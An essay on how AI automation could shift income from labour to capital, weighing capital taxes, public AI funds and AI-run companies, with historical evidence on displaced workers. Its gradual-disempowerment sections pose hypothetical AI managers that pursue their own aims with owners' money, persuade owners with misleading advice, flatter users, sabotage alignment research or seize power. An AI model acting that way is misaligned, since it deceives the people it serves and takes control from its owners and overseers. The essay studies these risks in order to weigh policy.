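The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which firms increase the capital they use per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. In Trammell and Patel's sense, capital and labour are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Suppose owners of capital get $40 of every $100 of income, and the amount of capital per worker doubles. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return on capital falls so far that the owners' share drops to 25%. With an elasticity of 2, their share rises to about 49%. It would be over 95% after ten doublings,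 and it tends to 1 as capital per worker keeps growing.

Trammell and Patel have good evidence about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the US economy. Nobody can have similar evidence about full automation, so the half of the argument about the future depends on AI and robots becoming able to produce close substitutes for everything people make or do. Even then, Trammell and Patel allow that some people might work for very high wages. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, wages hold steady while their share of a growing economy shrinks towards zero.

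### What Americans own

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. It equals the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by twice the average amount. The US figure for income before redistribution is 0.42, so if the average income were $100,000, the incomes of two random Americans would differ by $84,000 on average. For wealth the figure is 0.75, so the average gap would be $150,000 if average wealth were $100,000. (The essay originally gave 0.83 for wealth, but the report behind that number has gone offline.) About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022.

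If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel suggest it might reach about 0.95, because poorer people tend to own assets that would earn lower returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Property, usually their own home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. A family with a $300,000 house and a family with $300,000 in shares look equally rich today. If company profits rose tenfold, the second family might get ten times the dividends, but the first would still have one house to live in. Little of an ordinary home's value comes from land that a robot factory could use, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the value comes from the building, which wears out,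 and from being near other people, which may matter less when nobody commutes. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that land could still become valuable eventually. Homeowners also need less income than tenants.

Many people also can't buy into the companies that grow fastest. Private firms, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology that firms keep secret and small investors can't judge. Cameron (2026) says in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that OpenAI and Anthropic are moving towards selling shares to the public. Ordinary savers will then be able to invest, but they will have missed the earlier gains, which went to founders and early investors.

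Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose one family has $10 million and another has $100,000, and both earn 10% a year. The rich family saves four-fifths of its income, while the other needs most of its income to live on and saves a fifth. Their fortunes grow by 8% and 2% a year, so after fifty years the rich family has over 1,700 times as much as the other, up from 100 times. In the past, falling returns and rising wages would have counteracted this. A poor family could also hope to get rich by producing an entrepreneur, but Trammell and Patel expect that possibility to disappear once the best entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody already owns.

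### The cost of replacing every wage

Even so, people without capital need not be poor. Suppose an economy produces $100 a year and pays out $60 of it in wages. AI then replaces every worker, output rises to $1,000, and all of it goes to the owners. A 6% tax would pay everyone what they used to earn and leave the owners with $940, compared with $40 before. Because the $60 replaces wages before tax, the government could still tax it to fund schools and hospitals.

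The share needed depends on how much output has grown by the time the wages disappear:

| Output compared with today | Share needed to replace all wages | Years to get there at 3% growth | Years at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 30% | 23 | 4 |
| Ten times | 6% | 78 | 13 |
| A hundred times | 0.6% | 156 | 25 |

The early years would be the hardest. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages collapse after about three years. If output had been growing by 20% a year until then, replacing every wage would take about 35% of output. The later rows also slightly overstate what people could buy, since $60 would buy less if AI companies had bid up the price of land and energy. And people who once received 60% of the economy's income would receive 6%, which is relative disempowerment even if they live as well as before.

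These sums apply only to a country that can tax the owners. A country whose people had lost their export jobs to machines in the United States would have to rely on foreign taxpayers to fund transfers.

### Whether anyone would pay

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort if a government could stay in control and enforce it. But he calls this charity, because the recipients would have no leverage.

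Trammell and Patel argued that people could keep some power even if the economy didn't need their work, because AI may make it easier for ordinary people to cause enormous damage. They hoped society could turn this into a safer kind of influence, enough to demand a say in the laws. Kulveit answered that an engineered virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A government that feared such attacks would also have a reason to control its population more tightly. His objection seems right to me as a matter of incentives, since a government is at least as likely to respond to a threat with repression as with a pension.

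In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the state's billionaires. The tax was meant to raise roughly $100 billion over five years for health insurance, food stamps and other programmes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of California voters don't back proposed wealth tax, poll shows*. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reported, and the union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028.

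The spending fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that the rich would use their money to protect their position, but the result doesn't show how many votes it changed. Voters also had ordinary reasons to vote no. The California Budget & Policy Center warned that billionaires might leave the state, which would then lose their future income tax. Most Californians also still had wages, and might vote differently without them. In July, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reported a poll in which most Americans wanted AI firms to hand over half their stock. Answering a poll is easier than passing a law, but the poll suggests that the idea has some public support.

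### A tax on capital

Trammell and Patel mainly propose a steep tax on capital that takes a larger percentage from larger fortunes. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and top up small ones. They reason that people care less about money they leave behind than about money they expect to spend, so an inheritance tax should do less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as firms still employed them. He assumes that people save only if they expect some minimum return after tax, perhaps 3–5% a year, and otherwise spend the money. Suppose they want 5%, and a bottling firm is considering a $100,000 machine that would earn $8,000 a year after wear and tear. Without a tax, the return is 8%, so someone will pay for the machine. A 50% tax on the return would leave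 an investor only $4,000, or 4%, so the investor would spend the money instead. The bottlers would keep using the old equipment, and would produce and earn less than they would have with the new machine.

In the long run, investors still get their 5%, because firms buy only machines that earn at least 10% before tax. Workers bear the whole burden of the tax through lower wages. On these assumptions, even giving them all the revenue would not make up their loss, since the country would also have fewer machines. Albrecht adds that the easier it is to replace people with machines, the more firms cut back on machines when they are taxed. The conditions that make Trammell and Patel worry about inequality would therefore make their remedy less effective.

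He also doubts that labour's share would ever fall to zero. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return on top, a machine that costs $100 must bring in more than $33 a year. Capital can grow without limit only if new machines keep bringing in that much, however many already exist. He thinks capital's share might instead settle at 70% or 80%. That is a fair criticism of the extreme case, but a labour share of 20% could still leave many people needing another income.

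Mowshowitz complains that Albrecht analyses an economy in which workers still matter, when the question was about one in which they don't. They are describing different periods. A tax on capital can't be passed on through lower wages once there are hardly any wages, but it could do a lot of harm in the decades before then. How much harm depends on how savers behave, and Albrecht admits that his assumptions about them may not hold. For example, a billionaire who already saves nearly everything may keep doing so at a lower return. Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would slow growth, probably by more than it would today, but they still think it is worthwhile.

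Other taxes avoid some of the damage. A flat tax on spending, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, doesn't penalise saving, though Trammell and Patel point out that it would leave ownership of capital concentrated. A tax on land and natural resources doesn't reduce the supply of land. Trammell and Patel reject it as a way to contain inequality because natural resources earn at most about 5% of income. But 5% of the $1,000 economy is $50, nearly enough to replace the $60 of lost wages, so the tax could do much more to prevent poverty than to limit inequality.

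### Capital that can leave

A government that taxes capital may also drive it abroad. Factories rarely move, but their owners can build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If she invests all her earnings in the other country, she will have twice as much capital there after about a decade at a 5% annual return, or within a year at 100%. Robot factories would also make production easier to move because they wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, and some might operate at sea or in space.

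An agreement among all countries would solve this problem but not Albrecht's, because people could still respond by saving less. The agreement would also be hard to keep. Today's tax havens are small and rely on larger countries, which can punish them. In 2010, for example, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. In a fully automated economy, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

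Mowshowitz is less worried about this, at least on Earth. Governments can restrict the movement of money, and major powers can impose their will on weaker ones. He thinks a single state like California is in a much worse position, and that its wealth tax would have driven away the technology industry. Proposition 40 was meant to prevent this by covering anyone who lived in California at the start of 2026, but the courts might not have allowed that.

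### Payments, accounts and public funds

A basic income needs a tax or a fund to finance it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that governments could tax relevant companies or raise the capital gains tax to pay for one if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects fast growth to provide the tax base. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's proposals from April also include higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and perhaps taxes related to automated labour. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "early and exploratory".

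The main attraction of giving each person an endowment is that a government can cut a basic income in any budget, but would find it harder to take back assets that people already owned. The endowment would have to be large, however. Replacing a $60,000 wage takes $1.2 million at a 5% return, or $300,000 if AI raised returns to 20%. Someone who sold her shares and spent the money could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel suggest that the government might have to limit how fast people could spend.

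A public fund keeps the assets together and pays everyone a dividend. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would take 50% of the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay each American more than $1,000. The tax would apply to AI companies with over $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026), and a seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it considered harmful.

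OpenAI has offered much less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that AI companies each give the public a 5% stake. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that the company, which it valued at more than $850 billion, had been discussing a stake with the administration for over a year without setting terms. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. One option, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), was to put the shares into Trump accounts, which are government-backed investment accounts for children. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne's *A Piece of the Machine* (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for building AI as well as share the profits.

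These sums are small next to what people earn. A 5% stake in OpenAI alone would be worth about $43 billion, and a 5% dividend on that would give each American around $6 a year. Even Sanders's fund would pay out only $350 billion a year, while American employees earned nearly $16 trillion in 2025. At the same payout rate, the fund would have to be about 45 times as large to replace all their pay.

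A sovereign wealth fund that owned shares in AI companies might grow a great deal just when people needed it. If AI replaced most workers, the shares could soar as wages fell, and if it didn't, people would get smaller dividends but still have their jobs. The fund might also own the wrong companies, since nobody knows which firms will profit most from AI. Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds. Norway and Alaska built their funds on oil, which can't move to another country as an AI company could.

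Taking shares only once answers part of Albrecht's objection, because it doesn't reduce the return on future saving unless investors expect the government to do it again. The public would also keep its stake in a company wherever the company built its data centres. But a founder who feared losing half of her next company could start it abroad.

The state could instead own the compute itself and either rent it out or give every citizen a share of its use. In Restrepo's model, the public would then receive nearly all the gains from growth. But chips are an awkward asset for a government because they lose about 30% of their value a year. A $100 billion stock of chips would be worth about $17 billion after five years unless the government kept buying replacements. Trammell and Patel briefly consider a state that owns all capital and lets AI entrepreneurs compete to use it. This could be more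 efficient than private ownership, but they think the main reason to keep private property at all is probably that it spreads power among many people.

### Early laws and late taxes

In some economic models, the best policy is to wait before taxing AI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, distinguish AI from ordinary machinery, and office workers from manual workers. They find that a government should start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites similar work on robots, which supports subsidies while automation is new and a tax once robots are cheap and inequality has grown. A tax on AI alone would also exempt ordinary machinery, such as a bottling machine.

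Waiting is politically risky because people have more leverage while firms and governments still need their work. Governments could address this by passing laws now that take effect later. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework published alongside Amodei's essay, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, it would open investment accounts to more people and let them hold more kinds of asset. At 10%, it would prioritize expanded unemployment insurance. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would turn to new taxes and perhaps a basic income or public funds. Alongside the framework, Anthropic has committed $350 million for research and fellowships, not for payments to the public.

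Unemployment could be a poor trigger for payments. Benanav's street vendors are not unemployed. An accountant who lost her job to AI and found work as a waiter at a third of the pay would not be unemployed either, so she might never receive anything under a law that relied on the unemployment rate alone. Anthropic itself advises governments to watch wages and labour's share of income as well as unemployment.

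## Whether human owners would still decide what is produced

Taxes on capital and public funds can protect people only if humans still control the wealth. Trammell and Patel assume that humans would keep control. Kulveit and colleagues think control could eventually pass to AI systems, leaving even the owners without influence. In his 2025 reply, *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the power most people lost would go to other people.

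### What an AI system could earn

At present, AI systems earn nothing. If a firm uses AI to do a client's accounts, the client pays the firm and the profit goes to its shareholders. Davidson reasons that if this arrangement continued once AI did all the work, all income would go to humans who owned capital, though they might be a small minority.

If clients instead paid the AI system itself, an AI accountant might charge $50 a day when its computing power costs $10, leaving it $40 to save or spend. But copies of the accountant would undercut one another until the fee was close to $10. Each copy would then spend everything it earned on computing power and have nothing left to buy land or order goods. Davidson says that if AI wages somehow stayed high, governments could tax away more than half of the money and give it to people.

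A critic in the comments objected that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition pushes their prices towards their costs too. Some companies still earn more than their costs because of their size or their network of users, and they reinvest the difference. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall to the cost of computing, but thought they might come close.

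The tax could also be hard to collect. If an AI-run company buys $1 million of chips, an inspector can't easily tell whether it is investing for its shareholders or pursuing its own aims. Davidson agreed that spending on such aims could shift the economy towards AI systems' goals, even if the systems were never paid.

He sees no reason, though, why competition would push people to give AI systems property. An owner who wants to keep up with her rivals can let AI run her business without consulting her and still keep the profits. This is a good argument that human owners would keep the income, but a weaker one that they would decide what the economy produces, because this owner no longer decides anything about her business.

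### A pension fund with no human staff

Suppose 10,000 retired nurses jointly own a pension fund run by AI systems, which choose the investments, vote the fund's shares and answer members' letters. The fund has $2 billion, earns 10% a year after inflation and pays each member $10,000.

On Davidson's account, the nurses are in a strong position. Their managers take no salary, and if one AI company charges too much to run the fund, another will do it for less. The nurses spend their pensions on whatever they like, so firms have a reason to supply it. The nurses can also ask a second AI system to check the work of the one running the fund, and they can vote to pay themselves more. Retired people who own nothing have none of these advantages, and Davidson expects this inequality.

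Kulveit and colleagues' argument is relevant here because the nurses would direct a shrinking share of the fund's income. At first, they receive half of its $200 million annual income. If the membership and the pension stay the same and the fund reinvests the rest, after twenty years it has $7.7 billion and earns about $770 million a year. Every pension has arrived on time and nobody has stolen anything, but the $100 million the nurses spend is now only 13% of the income. AI systems decide where the other 87% goes, and they might invest it in mines, chip factories and power stations that sell mostly to other AI-run firms, because those pay the best return.

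Davidson could reply that the reinvested money still belongs to the nurses, who can draw on it whenever they choose. This is true if the managers would hand it over, the nurses would think to ask for it, and a court would back them in a dispute.

Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025) doubts that such a fund could even keep its share of the economy. Like today's small savers, it would struggle to buy into the new firms that grow fastest. It might invest in them through venture capital funds, but middlemen would take a cut at each stage and the members would have no control over what happened at the end of the chain. Davidson expects AI to invest on people's behalf much as venture capitalists do now. Another commenter added that any rule keeping ordinary people out of the best investments would keep AI systems out too, so the gains would go to the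 humans with access.

### Managers with aims of their own

Kulveit argues that if AI systems owned capital and had preferences, economists should count their spending as consumption, as they do people's. Suppose the nurses' AI manager had a slight liking for astronomy and lent to telescope makers on easy terms. The telescope makers would expand just as they would if human customers wanted more telescopes.

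Millidge argues that even small losses of this kind would add up. If human owners lost 1% of their share of the economy to AI systems in each round of investment, their share would halve after 69 rounds, or after 14 if they lost 5% each time. He expects rapid growth to make the rounds shorter. But the calculation assumes that people never regain any of what they lose. If they lost 1% in each round but also recovered 9% of what AI systems held, perhaps through taxes, their share would settle at 90% of the economy.

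Like Duvenaud, Millidge uses the landed aristocracy as his historical case, and he adds an explanation of how the landowners lost their lead. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set a rent that left the tenant with very little, but he knew much less about factories. Suppose a meadow was worth £100 a year as pasture, and a mill on the same spot would make £1,000. A landlord whose neighbours also had meadows to let might settle for £150, and the mill owner would keep the other £850. There were many landlords and few people who could run a mill, so most of the new wealth went to the mill owners.

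One reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families who survived, unlike the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Where aristocrats lost their land to revolution or conquest, their decline is weak evidence of what happens to owners in a peaceful economy. Britain is a better test, and what happened to its landowners resembles the relative disempowerment that Millidge expects for people.

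The bigger difficulty is that the mill owner wanted the £850 for himself and had a legal right to it. An AI system that runs a mill for its shareholders has no such right, and might not want the money. One reader suggested imagining that aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital also had that share of all industrialists and workers working to make them richer. They would then probably have kept their lead. Millidge sees little profit in building AI with independent long-term aims. He thinks such AI is more likely to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from firms gradually giving AI more autonomy.

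### Owners who want what AI suggests

The nurses might never ask for their money, because their AI manager could give them strong reasons each year to leave it invested, and they could vote to do so every time. Kulveit argues that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence people who are much richer. His example is anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan, often by people with hardly any money, which he says influence what Elon Musk thinks.

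Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. He also expects people visibly harmed by what they watch to lose status, and others to copy those who are doing well. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that people already own the companies that make clickbait. A shareholder who dislikes what such a company publishes still collects the dividend, and if she sells her shares, somebody else will buy them.

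Another commenter compared persuasive AI to Voltaire. The French court read him although he was hostile to it, because none of the writers who defended the aristocracy were nearly as witty. The commenter thought AI would make witty writing easy to produce, so even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of what AI wrote, their material might be about as engaging as the rest, and people might well prefer it. This is plausible for films and jokes, where audiences can choose among thousands. It is less reassuring for pension advice, where a reader may not be able to tell good reasons from bad ones, however much advice she gets.

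### Who enforces ownership

A stake in a pension fund is a database entry that has value only because a state will enforce it. Kulveit argued that people would rely more on this enforcement once they lived on capital income instead of wages. Davidson replied that they already depend on it completely, so he didn't see why the shift would make it more important. A co-author of Kulveit's answered that the shift would make a loss much more harmful. A nurse who loses her savings at forty can keep working, but she may starve if she loses her pension at eighty. Without wages, people of every age would be as vulnerable as she is at eighty.

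Kulveit also doubts that formal authority ensures real control. Britain's kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the proceeds. The tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has little say in the duties or how the money is spent. Companies could similarly keep earning money in their owners' names after the owners had stopped making decisions.

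A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted, including Louis XVI of France. The commenter thought this history looked more like AI seizing power in some countries and the rest surrendering. The objection is strong, because the monarchy is poor evidence that owners would lose their power without noticing, though it is still good evidence that a title can outlast the power that went with it.

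### Companies run by AI

AI systems have no legal identity, so they can't own property. Some American states have passed laws to keep it that way. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, and reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. A bill in Ohio would also stop AI systems from leading a business, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

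However, companies can own property, and the law is less clear about whether AI can run a company. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that govern themselves through software. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) cites a 2023 article in *Science* which argued that several states' laws do not clearly prevent AI from running a company.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp. AI systems would run it, and it could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose their ownership. The main purpose is accountability. If a swarm of short-lived AI agents breaks into a computer network, a court may be unable to work out which of them did it or who should pay. Each A-corp would have a digital key, and its AI manager could issue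 limited versions to other agents, such as one that allowed purchases of up to $100. The law would treat whatever an agent did with a key as the company's act. An A-corp that caused harm could lose money and computing power, which would give the AI systems running it a reason to obey the law even if they didn't care about it.

The plan seems to fit Davidson's account because people would own every A-corp, but a footnote in the paper describes how some of the money could pass to AI. An owner could take everything the company had and close it down. If the company was doing well, though, she might prefer to pay its AI managers a salary, in the form of permission to use some of its assets for their own goals. Suppose the company earns $1 million a year, and would earn $1.1 million if its managers could spend 5% of the profit as they liked. The owner would then get $1,045,000, and a rival who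 refused to pay would fall behind. Davidson couldn't find a competitive reason to give AI systems wealth, but this would be one. It applies only if the managers have goals of their own and work better when they can pursue them.

Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps might come to control much of the economy, but reply that there is a good chance the gains from automation would otherwise go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, and voters could keep A-corps out of critical industries. These safeguards rely on people keeping their political influence after losing most of their economic influence, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

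Delaware may test a similar idea. A draft law would create an "artificial intelligence company", run by an AI agent and with a single member, either a person or another company. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that the chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to the state's governor in October to request documents. By 19 November nobody had introduced the bill, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Quinn also describes an experiment at a shop in San Francisco, where an AI agent called Luna already sets prices, chooses the stock and hires staff.

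In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose companies of this kind. They think almost any rights for AI would lead to more rights and eventually to people losing power, so they want the law to require human control of AI systems. Davidson would also want a person to own any AI-run company, at least until there was strong evidence that AI could be trusted.

Human owners may not supervise their AI companies closely, though. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca points out that AI companies would cost almost nothing to create. If an owner divided $1 million equally among a hundred of them, someone who suffered $500,000 of harm from one could recover only $10,000. With only $10,000 at risk in each company, the owner would have less reason to watch what it did. Zucca proposes combining the liability of all companies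 under the same control and making AI developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models.

### If AI did exactly what its owners wanted

Much of this dispute depends on how well AI follows its owners' intentions. A perfectly faithful AI manager would not favour telescope makers or write the nurses misleading letters, and it would warn the nurses if they were losing control. Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and chief executives with such advisers could lose their power by accident. He argues that only a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies, and that they could keep bargains more easily because they would deal with one another repeatedly.

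He also doubts that AI would remain slightly unfaithful for long, because millions of AI systems could research the problem for years. If they were reasonably trustworthy, they would probably make progress. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI seizing power. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that a solution might exist but go unused if it put firms at a competitive disadvantage.

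Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about what counts as solving the problem. Kulveit thinks people could lose control even if AI did what its developers wanted and settled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI met that standard. He guesses that everyone losing power despite a technical solution is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

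Even if AI were perfectly obedient, it would still matter whom it obeyed. Kulveit says that a government's AI systems might serve the state as an institution, in which case politicians could end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. In his similar example about wealth, a philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AI in charge because people would be less reliable guardians, and has it reinvest whatever it earns. When he later changes his mind, the AI keeps doing exactly what he originally asked, and nobody receives the income or can redirect it. Enough foundations like this could own much of the economy without any AI system having disobeyed anyone.

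Owners might also give up control knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines people who accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over what they own afterwards. Anyone who refused such a deal might be unable to compete with those who took it. Davidson tried to construct a similar case, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells them unwelcome truths, and the few people who still want the truth own less than 1% of the world's wealth. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely, partly because companies would want truthful AI for their own use.

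Obedient AI would not protect the nurses from their government either. If ministers decided to seize the pension fund, the government's AI systems would carry out the order as faithfully as the fund's managers had served the nurses. The nurses would lose everything they owned to other people rather than to AI.

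## What happened to workers whose skills lost their market value

Machines and foreign competition have destroyed the market for many particular skills, though no country has yet had a whole population whose work nobody wanted. Historians and economists have traced what happened to the workers who had those skills. Most found some kind of work again, but many earned much less for the rest of their working lives, and when better jobs appeared, they mostly went to other people.

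### The handloom weavers

In the 1780s, new spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap and plentiful in Britain, and manufacturers needed people to weave it. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that there were 37,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. He calculates their earnings by subtracting the cost of yarn and the manufacturer's costs and income from the price of a standard piece of cloth, and the results broadly match wage records from the time. Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's.

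Handloom weavers' high pay made it worthwhile to replace them. The first commercially successful power loom averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good weaver averaged 65. By Allen's calculation, the loom was just fast enough to undercut a weaver at the high wages of the time. At the earlier, lower wages, it would have needed about 70 passes a minute. Linen weavers in Ulster, who earned about a shilling a day, kept their handlooms through the 1840s. Manufacturers there switched to power looms in earnest only after the Famine, when labour became scarce and wages rose.

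Power looms wove 10% of Britain's cotton cloth in 1820 and 95% in 1845. Handloom weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, but there were still 227,000 of them in 1832, so the number of jobs hid much of the harm for a decade. Like Bengal's labourers a century later, many had work that no longer paid enough to live on decently. Their numbers then fell to 60,000 by 1845 and 10,000 by 1860.

Real wages in Britain began to rise generally around the 1840s, probably because new and more productive kinds of work had appeared. A boy who took up hand weaving at fifteen in 1815 would have been forty by then, and his trade never recovered. By mid-century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. The mills hired mostly women to tend the power looms and paid them less than hand weavers had earned.

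The weavers had little protection. Few of them could vote, and Parliament refused them a minimum wage in 1808. Parish relief, which local ratepayers funded, helped some through the worst years.

Factory yarn became so cheap that women who spun at home had to stop, which Allen considers the first case of large-scale technological unemployment. The women came to depend on their families, and their households had to manage on the husband's wage. For farm labourers, that meant eating potatoes and porridge instead of white bread and beef. In the 1820s, the journalist William Cobbett wrote that the women and girls of one Gloucestershire village had become a "surplus popalashon".

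### After a mass layoff

Modern payroll records allow a closer comparison between people who lose their jobs and people who don't. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) compares 6,435 people in Pennsylvania who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 with workers who stayed with one employer throughout. Those who left had all worked for the same firm for at least six years by 1980, and each firm had shrunk by at least 30% from its 1970s peak.

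Workers who lost their jobs at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s, in 1987 dollars, about $2,800 less than the comparison group. By 1986 they earned $19,759, and the gap had grown to about $8,000. Their pay had fallen by about $2,100 while the comparison group's had risen by about $3,100, so the layoff had cost them about $5,200 a year.

Across the whole sample, the loss after five years was about 25% of previous earnings, and it had barely shrunk since the third year. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that if it continued until retirement, each worker would lose the equivalent of a lump sum of about $80,000. Unemployment accounted for at most a quarter of the loss, and most of it came from lower pay in later jobs.

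Workers' losses depended on their old industry and their next job. Workers from steel and other primary metals lost 40% of their earnings, while those from finance, insurance and property lost 3.5%. Factory workers who found another factory job lost under 20%, but those who left manufacturing lost 38%. Even people who returned to the same narrow industry lost 17%, although other firms there clearly still wanted their general skills. They may have lost a union wage, or knowledge useful only to their old employer. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about people who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. Their hourly pay dropped and recovered slowly, mainly because they had lost either specific skills or a job that suited them unusually well.

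The Pennsylvania results don't apply to everyone who loses a job. Long-serving workers made up only about 18% of Americans displaced in those years, and those with shorter tenures probably lost less. But Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of long-serving workers who left their jobs and never again had earnings in the state's records, because some of them had moved away or become self-employed. Counting all of them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

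Unemployment insurance helped for the first year or so, but only a little over 40% of the workers received any around the time they left their jobs, and it did nothing for people who had found worse jobs. Retraining also did little. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that a programme would have to spend about $50,000 on each worker to make up a loss of $6,000 a year, even with an excellent return of 12%. Typical programmes spent a few thousand dollars. Jacobson and colleagues suggested instead paying workers part of the difference between their old and new wages. This would also help an accountant who becomes a waiter, while a scheme tied to the unemployment rate could miss them.

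### Places that recovered and people who didn't

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets according to how much their factories competed with China's growing exports. To separate the effect of this competition from other causes of job loss, they used the growth in China's sales to other rich countries. They estimated that Chinese competition caused about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Disability, retirement and medical payments rose in the more exposed places, but by much less than earnings fell.

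*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that used records of individual workers to track both from 2000 to 2019, found that places exposed to Chinese imports eventually recovered their jobs, but many of the workers did not recover their earnings. Its estimates can be illustrated with two otherwise similar areas, each with 100,000 people of working age in 2000, one of them more exposed to Chinese imports by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ). By 2019, the more exposed area would have about 1,380 fewer manufacturing jobs than the other but 3,490 more jobs of other kinds, a net gain of 2,110 relative to the other area. The share of its people in work would still be about one percentage point lower, because its population would also have grown faster.

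The recovery took more than a decade, and the new jobs went mostly to young adults who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. Many of these jobs were in shops, restaurants, schools and clinics, and well over half of the new jobs paid wages in the bottom third of the national range.

The former factory workers were less likely to be employed in 2010 than similar workers elsewhere, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. But Autor and colleagues found that the workers never fully recovered their lost earnings. Those who had started in the bottom or middle third of earners, including some who kept their factory jobs, became less likely to reach the top third. The workers also became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave for places with more work. Many stayed in the same area as they grew old.

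Autor and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pensions and public health insurance helped the exposed towns recover. In their account, federal money paid for the care of retired factory workers, and that care created jobs for nurses and other newcomers. If they are right, the towns recovered partly on taxes from people still working elsewhere.

These studies also can't measure the total effect on the country, because they compare more exposed places with less exposed ones and so miss effects common to both, such as lower prices. Chinese goods were cheaper for shoppers everywhere, including people who had lost their jobs, but a worker who lost a quarter of their salary would have to save a lot on purchases to make up for it.

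### Neighbourhoods without work

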